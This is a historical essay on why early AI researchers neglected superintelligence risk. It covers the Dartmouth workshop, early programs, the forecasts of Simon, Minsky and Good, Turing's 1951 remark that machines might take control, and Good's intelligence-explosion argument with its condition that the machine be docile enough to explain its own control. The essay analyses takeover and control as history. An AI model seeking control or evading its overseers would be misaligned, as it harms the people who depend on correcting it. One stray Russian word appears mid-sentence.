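# Why the Risks of Superintelligence Went Almost Unstudied in the 1950s and 1960s

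## What is the puzzle, and what was AI research like at the time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the United States in the mid-1950s, within a decade of the first computers that could store their own programs. Its founders wanted machines that could reason, learn and use language, and several of them expected machines as capable as people within a few decades. Such a machine might escape its makers' control or pursue goals they never intended. Many researchers now study how to prevent this, but almost nobody did in the 1950s and 1960s.

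The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that people have expected human-level machines since the 1940s, often about twenty years away, and that the pioneers of AI believed such machines were close. Yet they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety or to the ethics of creating artificial minds. Bostrom finds this astonishing, even though standards for thinking through new technology were low at the time. He does qualify the claim, saying that the pioneers ignored the risk "for the most part". One page earlier he quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about keeping a superhuman machine under control.

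Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The two overlap, because a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be far better at many of them, according to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. So anyone who forecast a human-level machine in 1960 had, strictly speaking, already forecast a partly superhuman one, though Bostrom thinks most of the pioneers never drew that conclusion.

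AI safety is research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The name came into use after the 1950s and 1960s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. It dates formal work and a more standard vocabulary to the 2000s, beginning with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The lack of papers on "AI safety" in 1960 therefore proves little. A fair search would look for anyone who asked, in any terms, whether a thinking machine would do what its makers wanted, and what to do if it did not.

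The pioneers may have cared about the risks, and later readers may have missed it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives this some support, listing Alan Turing's 1951 statement that machines might take control and Good's 1959 description of runaway machine improvement. But Turing died in 1954, before the field had its name, and Good does not appear among the people who gathered to found it. Researchers may also have known, whatever they told the public, that they were very far from a powerful machine. Or the danger may have been hard to see without another half-century of thinking. They may also have seen it well enough and left it for later.

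### A field of a few dozen people

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came before AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, from the Greek for "steersman". Its central idea was feedback, in which a device measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. One example is the homeostat, built by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It had four units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed at the centre while the system was stable. When a needle swung to the end of its range, the machine changed some of its own connections and tried again. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reports from participants' notes that the time the device needed to solve a problem rose exponentially with the number of units.

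John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, was editing a volume of papers with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*, and by McCarthy's account in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), any phrase that suggested machine intelligence was ruled out. Many of the papers disappointed McCarthy. He named his next project "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast". According to Solomonoff, he also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The new field therefore began at some distance from one of the people most likely to raise concerns about it, as Wiener went on to publish a warning about learning machines in 1960.

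In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for a two-month summer workshop of ten men. They would work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They worried less about slow computers than about their own inability to write programs that made full use of them. One of their seven topics was self-improvement, which they thought any "truly intelligent machine" would probably undertake. Good later based his argument about superhuman machines on much the same idea.

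The proposal does not mention risk. That is weak evidence of indifference, because people are unlikely to raise misgivings in a request for summer funding. Still, one of the main ideas behind the later worry was on the research agenda from the start.

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the organisers wanted, and one of its directors called the grant a "modest gamble". The workshop ran for about eight weeks in the summer of 1956. Ray Solomonoff, a participant who took extensive notes, recorded twenty people in all. Only he, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky stayed throughout, and between three and eight people attended on a given day. McCarthy asked the others about working together on chess, without success. Fifty years later, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI. He thought the главный problem with the plan was that everyone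 arrived with a research agenda and kept to it.

Afterwards McCarthy sent round a list of 47 participants, visitors and other people interested in the subject. Few of them worked on AI full time. *The Dartmouth Conference* calls Allen Newell the first computer-based AI professional, and McCarthy himself had switched to full-time AI work only in 1955. The work went on in a handful of places. Newell and Herbert Simon were at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and had close ties to the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the military. McCarthy and Minsky won backing for a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958. IBM had several people in the field, but by McCarthy's account the company turned against AI in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983.

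The field's small size partly explains why so few researchers studied these risks. If one researcher in fifty had taken up safety, that would have been about one person on McCarthy's whole list. But Bostrom complains that the pioneers did not give the subject even lip service, and even a small field could have mentioned the risks in a paragraph at the end of a paper.

### What the programs could do

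Only two teams came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. One was Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw, whose Logic Theorist dates from December 1955, according to the National Academies Press's *Allen Newell*. The program looked for proofs of theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

Trying every possible sequence of steps works only for short proofs. Bostrom gives the example of a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. Finding a five-line proof means searching 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 combinations, while a fifty-line proof means searching 5<sup>50</sup>, or about 8.9 × 10<sup>34</sup>. This growth is called the "combinatorial explosion", and it was a problem throughout the field. The Logic Theorist used heuristics to try to limit the search. These are rules of thumb that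 pick out promising steps but don't guarantee a proof. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* records that it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85.

The logician Hao Wang was not impressed. He spent the summer of 1958 at IBM writing a program that used a systematic procedure instead of rules of thumb. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) he reported that it proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent on input and printing. It took about 3 seconds to prove a theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, and about 6 seconds to prove one that the Logic Theorist had failed to prove after 23 minutes. Wang granted that the comparison was in a sense unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he still concluded that his rivals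 had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". So anyone who followed the field in 1960 could read how modest its showpiece was. But in the same paper Wang expected machines to prove difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future".

The only other results came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who worked alone on machine learning in his spare time. His checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), usually looked at least three moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. It learned partly by storing positions with their scores. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. It also learned how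 much weight to give each feature. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could play better than Samuel.

Samuel had to set the sign of the term for piece advantage by hand. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. This is close to the modern worry that a more capable machine need not have better aims. Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's version of it, the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Samuel mentioned the matter as a detail of programming. It suggests that the problem was visible on a small scale in the machines of the day, even if a checkers program that gave away its pieces was unlikely to alarm anyone.

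Samuel was also careful about how widely his method applied, as it needed reprogramming for each new task. He expected general-purpose learning machines to come from artificial networks of nerve cells, but wrote that "we have a long way to go" before practical devices. Even at checkers, the program lost all four of its correspondence games against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, in 1965. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described the program as much improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters".

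The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed around 1960, was the closest thing to an attempt at general intelligence. It used means-ends analysis, comparing its current position with the goal and looking for an operation that would reduce a difference between them. If the operation did not yet apply, the program set a subgoal of making it apply. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run in logic. Near the end, the program has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds the difference in the left-hand part, applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", checks that the expressions now match, and stops. The same method could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. According to a textbook passage from Taylor & Francis, it did not scale up, again because of the combinatorial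 explosion.

These programs did things that sceptics had said no machine could do, which encouraged bold forecasts. But they also failed outside small, tidy problems, which gave their makers good reason to doubt those forecasts in private.

### What each explanation predicts

The disbelief explanation is that researchers neglected safety because they did not believe the forecasts of near-term machine intelligence. If that is right, their letters, notebooks and internal plans should be more cautious than their speeches. The bold dates should come from a few people with something to gain, and their colleagues should not have taken those dates seriously. Bostrom gives one reason to be suspicious of such forecasts, which is that twenty years may be about what remains of a forecaster's career, so a forecast at that distance risks little embarrassment. The explanation also implies that anyone who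 sincerely expected human-level machines soon should have worried more than the rest, so sincere believers who kept just as quiet would count against it.

A few relevant private records survive from Dartmouth. In August 1956 Ray Solomonoff noted that the engineer Julian Bigelow was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. In his own summary of the summer, Solomonoff complained of "how poor most thought in this field is", but conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine simply by working on more and more interesting special problems. These were doubts about the speed of progress and the quality of the research, and neither man was saying that a thinking machine could not be built.

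On the postponement explanation, researchers accepted that a danger might come but left it for later. Supporting this explanation requires more specific evidence, in the form of passages that raise the danger and then put it off, ideally with a reason, such as that nobody can design safeguards for a machine nobody can yet describe. Some of these passages should come from people who took the forecasts seriously. Silence counts against postponement, because people can't put off a problem they have never considered. Silence fits better with disbelief, or with the danger having been hard to see. If the danger was hard to see, readers should have taken it up once somebody set out the argument clearly in print.

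Disbelief and postponement are not always easy to tell apart. Someone in 1960 who thought human-level machines were a century away would have rejected the twenty-year forecasts and also left safety to later generations. The two explanations are easier to separate in people who sincerely predicted a short date. Later growth in safety research, alongside renewed belief in near-term AI, would fit both explanations. Researchers might have started work because they now believed the forecasts, or because they thought the time for the postponed work had come. But if the argument had by then been in print for decades, such growth would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people had simply failed to see the danger.

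## How soon did researchers expect thinking machines, and how sure were they?

Both explanations start from the published forecasts, most of which later writers know from a single quotable sentence each. Some of these sentences make weaker claims when read in context, and a journalist may have invented the boldest one.

Turing made one of the earliest forecasts. In 1950 he proposed judging whether a machine could think by whether its typed answers resembled a person's. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarise his forecast as a 30% pass rate by the year 2000, which was then fifty years away. The founders of AI gave shorter timelines.

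### Simon's ten years and his twenty

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to schedule production and run factories. He had prepared it with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon discussed problems that his audience's methods could not solve, because the goals were vague or there was no known procedure for computing an answer. One example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who has to find words rather than numbers. Simon said computers were beginning to solve such problems by using rules of thumb.

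He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

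Shortly before making the predictions, Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", according to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He described the Logic Theorist and a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. After the predictions, he made his broadest claim, that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The ten-year limit applied only to the four feats, and he put no date on this general claim. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts to read them in context. He finds it unclear what Simon meant by the general claim, though the predictions beside it suggest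 that Simon expected very general machines within a few decades.

Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the first AI researchers expected great chess to rest on the same principles as all intelligent behaviour. If so, Simon's forecast of a champion program within ten years implied general intelligence not long after. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it was not generally intelligent.

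The journalist Gilbert Burck surveyed the field for *Fortune* in October 1964, three years before Simon's predictions were due. Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that Simon still stood by all four, and that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice.

Simon's most quoted forecast comes from his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which said machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This was a claim about technology. Turning to economics, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and some face-to-face services. He also expected them to spend somewhat less time on the organisation's daily work and somewhat more on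 maintaining the system that did it.

Comparative advantage depends on relative ability. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do a hundred times as many calculations as a person but only twice as many repairs. The machine is better at both, but a firm that is short of machines will get more done if it uses them for calculations and leaves the repairs to people.

Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level machines at all. That probably goes too far, because the doctrine of comparative advantage holds even when machines are better at everything, so Simon could believe both sentences. But the passage does change the picture of 1980, since Simon described workplaces where people and machines still divided the work according to what each did relatively well, rather than a machine that had far surpassed its makers. The economist Richard Langlois reads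 the essay in much the same way. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), he contrasts it with Simon's "most strident predictions" about AI and thinks it has held up remarkably well. If the whole essay had worried a reader in 1960, the worry would have been about the job market.

### Minsky, and the quotation he disowned

Marvin Minsky's forecasts became firmer during the 1960s. In 1961, when he was 33, his forecast was tentative and loosely dated: "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. In Burck's article three years later, Minsky said computers could become smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, but only if very smart people worked very long hours. He thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers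 worked hard, and might never come if they loafed.

By 1967 most of the hedging had gone. Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The predicted date had hardly changed. The 1964 forecast of thirty years pointed to 1994, and a generation of 25 to 30 years from 1967 would end between 1992 and 1997.

In November 1970 Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a much bolder forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach added that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful, and that many said to allow fifteen years instead.

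Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, though the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a robot like Shakey could work on the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor at the time.

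The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had published three years earlier. He would have had to cut his estimate from a generation to between three and eight years.

Minsky's denial is also open to doubt. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using that line was from 1981, and the earliest of McCarthy's own version, "five to 500 years", was from 1977. Someone who thought it might take four hundred years is also unlikely to have written the 1967 sentence. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had kept a copy of the rebuttal. Even so, the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone believed, because it is disputed and the article is so careless, and it is best left out of the count.

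It is unclear how soon McCarthy himself expected thinking machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That would make him the boldest of these researchers, but it is a secondhand account written 25 years later.

### Good's moving date

Good gave dates more often than Simon or Minsky did, usually with a margin of error. He first did so in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989 counted from 1959.

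Good's guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He gave no figure for that chance. If he had put it at 60%, and the chance of the brain arriving between 1972 and 1989 at 70% if one was built in that century, his overall probability for those years would have been 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Writers who quote the twenty years without the condition make him sound surer than he was.

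Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". A good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. So his date for a useful artificial brain was also, give or take a few years, his date for superintelligence.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was more specific about both the date and the route. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had been human for only about a million years. He concluded that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one that matched the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that.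 People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars. That is about $500 million, with a range from about $50 million to $5 billion. His cost range spanned a factor of a hundred, but he named a single year. He based the cost on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, which puts the central figure at about five cents a neuron. He also said that his expectations might be wrong, because there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence. In that case, computers would be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as retrieving information. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

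Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, within the twentieth century. This forecast is weaker than a guess of 1978, because it extends to 2000 and claims only better than even odds. He introduced his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. He had also become more pessimistic about funding. Simulating every neuron at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million before the machine existed.

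In 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he gave a date of "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The central date was sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962, which is roughly the change one would expect from an honest forecaster who had watched the 1960s go by. He now put the machine 24 years away, up from 16 in 1962.

### Longer dates, and no dates at all

Others who knew the field well were more guarded. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) agreed that machines would one day do most kinds of thinking better than people, but he put this "in the distant future". In the meantime he wanted a close working partnership between people and computers, with the people setting the goals. To estimate how long it would last, he used the view of an Air Force study group, which thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking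 of military significance. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Claude Shannon, one of the four researchers who wrote the Dartmouth proposal, expected more from some methods than from others. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes at length, he predicted remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in programs that worked by rules of thumb. He expected little that was spectacular over the same period from imitating the brain's nerve cells, the approach Good had pinned his hopes on, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. The brain had some ten billion neurons, while the best simulations had a few thousand, and nobody would know how to wire up ten billion parts even if they had them.

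At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could be made to read print faster than a person. He also said that with more memory the 704 might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had told Pierce that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false, but Pierce said he was "not at all converted".

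Burck's article in *Fortune* has the best description of how the work looked from inside. It comes from John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who by Burck's account disagreed about almost everything. They compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tried their axes on twigs and built boats out of paper. In principle the pioneers could cut down any tree, but some trees might be several miles thick, and the continent might be two light-years across. They saw no river of molten lava, meaning an obstacle that would prove their tools useless. Someone with this view could sincerely believe in human-level machines but have no idea when they would come.

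Arthur Samuel, who also spoke to Burck, thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He thought copying the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But his own figures of ten billion cells with a hundred connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion. That is only about twice the top of Good's range, though neither side had much basis for its numbers.

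Writing in a leading business magazine in 1964, Burck discussed Newell, Simon and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists" and described Samuel as close to the centre of the field. His readers could therefore learn that the famous forecasts came from one end of the range of opinion.

### What the forecasts were about, and how many people made them

The forecasts differ in what they predicted as much as in when. The table leaves out the *Life* quotation and Moravec's recollection of McCarthy.

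| What the forecaster predicted | Forecaster and year | Date | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow feats** | | | |
| Chess champion, important theorem, admired music | Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 | Flatly |
| Reasonable conversation | Minsky, 1964 | 1969 to 1974 | "May", given hard work |
| **Human level or somewhat above** | | | |
| Any work a person can do | Simon, 1960 | By 1980 | Flatly, about technology only |
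| Machines surpass people in general intelligence | Minsky, 1961 | Within a lifetime | "May" |
| Smarter than people in many ways | Minsky, 1964 | About 1994 | Given very long hours |
| Problem of AI "substantially solved" | Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | "Convinced" |
| **Superintelligence** | | | |
| Useful brain, then an explosion | Good, 1959 | 1972 to 1989 | If it happens within a century |
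| Explosive development of science | Good, 1962 | 1978 | "For what it is worth" |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1965 | By 2000 | "More probable than not" |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | Ten years either way |

Four men made all of these forecasts, and two of them, Simon and Newell, worked as a pair. Good made all the dated forecasts of superintelligence. He was also the only one of the four who wrote about control, and he was outside the main AI laboratories. Minsky came closest to him by forecasting a machine that would surpass people in general intelligence, but such a machine might surpass them only slightly, and Minsky did not say what would happen next.

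Two studies have looked at old forecasts in bulk. Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI by who had made them. Only five were pre-1971 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warns against drawing firm conclusions from the collection, partly because the searchers may have gathered whatever was easiest to find. He came across other forecasts that they had missed. But he also read widely in the period's literature, and reports that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would reach human level.

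Muehlhauser points out that sceptics may have had less reason to write than optimists, so the published record may make the field look more hopeful than it was. He knows of no survey of researchers' expectations from before 1972. He thinks excitement about AI was at its peak from 1956 to 1973, but also that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions. He guesses that after less than 15 hours of reading, mostly in the company of people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight, but he is right that the grounds for doubt were available at the time.

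Armstrong and colleagues studied a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. They reduced each timeline to a single median date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the experts' dates were spread about as widely as the non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. The dates did not converge over time. More than a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, among experts and non-experts alike. The team also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

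This is weaker evidence about the 1960s than it appears. Most of the collection may well come from later decades, since Muehlhauser's has so few early forecasts. The two studies are also not independent, because people working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled both sets of forecasts. Still, the early forecasts fit the pattern. Simon's 1960 forecast was for twenty years ahead, as was the middle of Good's 1959 range, and Good's later guesses were for 16 and 24 years ahead. When so many people choose about the same distance regardless of the year or what they know, we can learn little about the state of the technology from the number, though the forecasters may still believe it.

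Armstrong and colleagues also examined the Dartmouth proposal as a prediction, and they judge it less harshly than most. Its authors had built computers and programs, had split the problem into parts, and knew some of the difficulties. In 1955 it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. But it did not acknowledge that some parts might turn out to be much harder than others. The IBM 701, which one of the proposal's authors had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Expecting intelligence from such machines meant assuming that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary, and the proposal did not defend that assumption.

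Simon gave confident timelines for thinking machines in 1957 and 1960, as did Minsky by 1967. Good's dates were also early, but he attached conditions, ranges and odds to them, and he moved them when progress was slow. Most AI researchers published no timeline, and some of the best known, including Shannon and Samuel, publicly doubted the bolder claims. The neglect of safety is therefore most puzzling in Simon and Minsky, who were confident that human-level machines would arrive within their own working lives and gave little sign of expecting machines to go much beyond that level.

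## What did Turing and Good say about machines beyond human control?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good both said publicly that they expected machines to overtake people. They were friends who had worked together on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. They also talked about intelligent machines there, according to the film-maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, so they probably did not arrive at their warnings independently.

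### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing (1951) gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

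Turing's argument relies on learning that accumulates. A machine could keep what it had learned and share it, whereas a person's knowledge dies with them and every child starts again. Unlike Good's later argument, Turing's did not require machines that redesign themselves. But he went straight from greater intelligence to control, without asking what goals the machines would have or how they would gain power over anything. He proposed no response to this prospect. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

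He was more guarded in the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. Most of it defends the idea that a computer could imitate a brain. A digital computer with the right program and enough storage can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a computer could imitate that too. Turing thought this would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and a program nobody yet knew how to write.

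Turing also answered the obedience argument, that a machine can do only what people have told it to do. He agreed that a working machine follows its orders, but said the people who give them need not know what will result. He was defending the idea that machines can be original. His reply also applies to danger, since a machine could follow every instruction and still do something nobody wanted, but Turing did not make that connection.

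Turing raised the danger near the end, among what he called the irrational reasons for disliking the idea of thinking machines. A machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He said pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, but nobody worries about that because it seems millions of years away. The danger from machines was much closer, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it remote "but not astronomically remote", and thought it could well cause anxiety.

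Turing set a thousand years as the outer limit for the danger and gave no nearer date. In the same talk he still gave the end of the century as the likely date for a machine whose typed answers could pass for a person's. A listener could therefore have thought the danger was fifty years away or nine hundred.

Speakers on this subject usually ended by reassuring their audience that there was something no machine could ever do, such as write good English. Turing refused to do this. The only restraint he asked for was that nobody put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He ended by recommending trying to build a thinking machine, because it would help people learn how they themselves think.

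No recording of the BBC talk or any other recording of Turing survives, according to The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018). His scripts survive. In 1962, Good cited Turing's 1950 paper on machine thinking, but Good's 1965 paper on superhuman machines cites nothing by Turing in its reference list.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good began to develop his argument in the same year as Turing's talks. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming. By 1959 he was predicting an "explosion" of machine design that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human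 beings".

The famous version of Good's argument takes up one paragraph of his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

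The machine is skilled at design by definition, so the open question is whether anyone can build such a machine.

Good also compares the machine with individual people, but large teams design computers. A machine could be better than any single engineer and still be slower than all of them together. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay on the social implications of AI, where he wrote that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, whereas the members of a human committee have to rely on speech.

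The weakest step in Good's argument is the one from "better machines" to an "explosion". Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each redesign gains half as many points as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the scores never pass 120. If each new machine is 10% better than the last, the scores pass 1,000 after 25 redesigns. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the second is an explosion. Good gave no reason in 1965 to expect the second, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

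Good knew of some reasons for doubt, though he left them out of the 1965 paragraph. In the notes to the 1962 essay, he had wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, and so "mentally unbalanced", but he found other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable.

Under Good's condition about docility, people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on the answer only if the machine were already honest and cooperative. It would not have to stay cooperative for long, because even in a short time it could explain how to keep its successors cooperative for good. But Good did not say how to secure that initial cooperation. He also left the condition out of his conclusions, where he described the machine simply as the last invention that people need make.

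### What the rest of the paper is about

Good's paper is 58 pages long (pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*). The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four pages, and much of it concerns cost, chess and the number of neurons in the brain. The remarks about danger would fit on half a page. Besides the condition that the machine be docile, Good mentions that the human race might become redundant and that people will fear the machines as well as respect them. He also asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an old one.

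More than half the paper is about memory and the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to a group of neurons that fire together, called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which could stay active after the full assembly stopped firing and influence which thought came next. He used this to explain how people recall things and how a brain might store meaning.

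Good also worked out why a machine would need to store meanings. If a person can express each idea in a hundred sentences, a machine that linked sentences would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for every link between two ideas. Such savings mattered because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive. He was trying to work out how to build one, and control was a side issue.

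Good's audience probably heard even less about it. The paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, including one in the AI sessions of a large engineering meeting. That talk was published as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence".

### Why survival was supposed to depend on the machine

The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good then turns immediately to the brain. He comes closest to defending the claim two pages later, when he writes that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. It would cause social problems, but it might solve them, along with the problems that "microbes and men" had already created.

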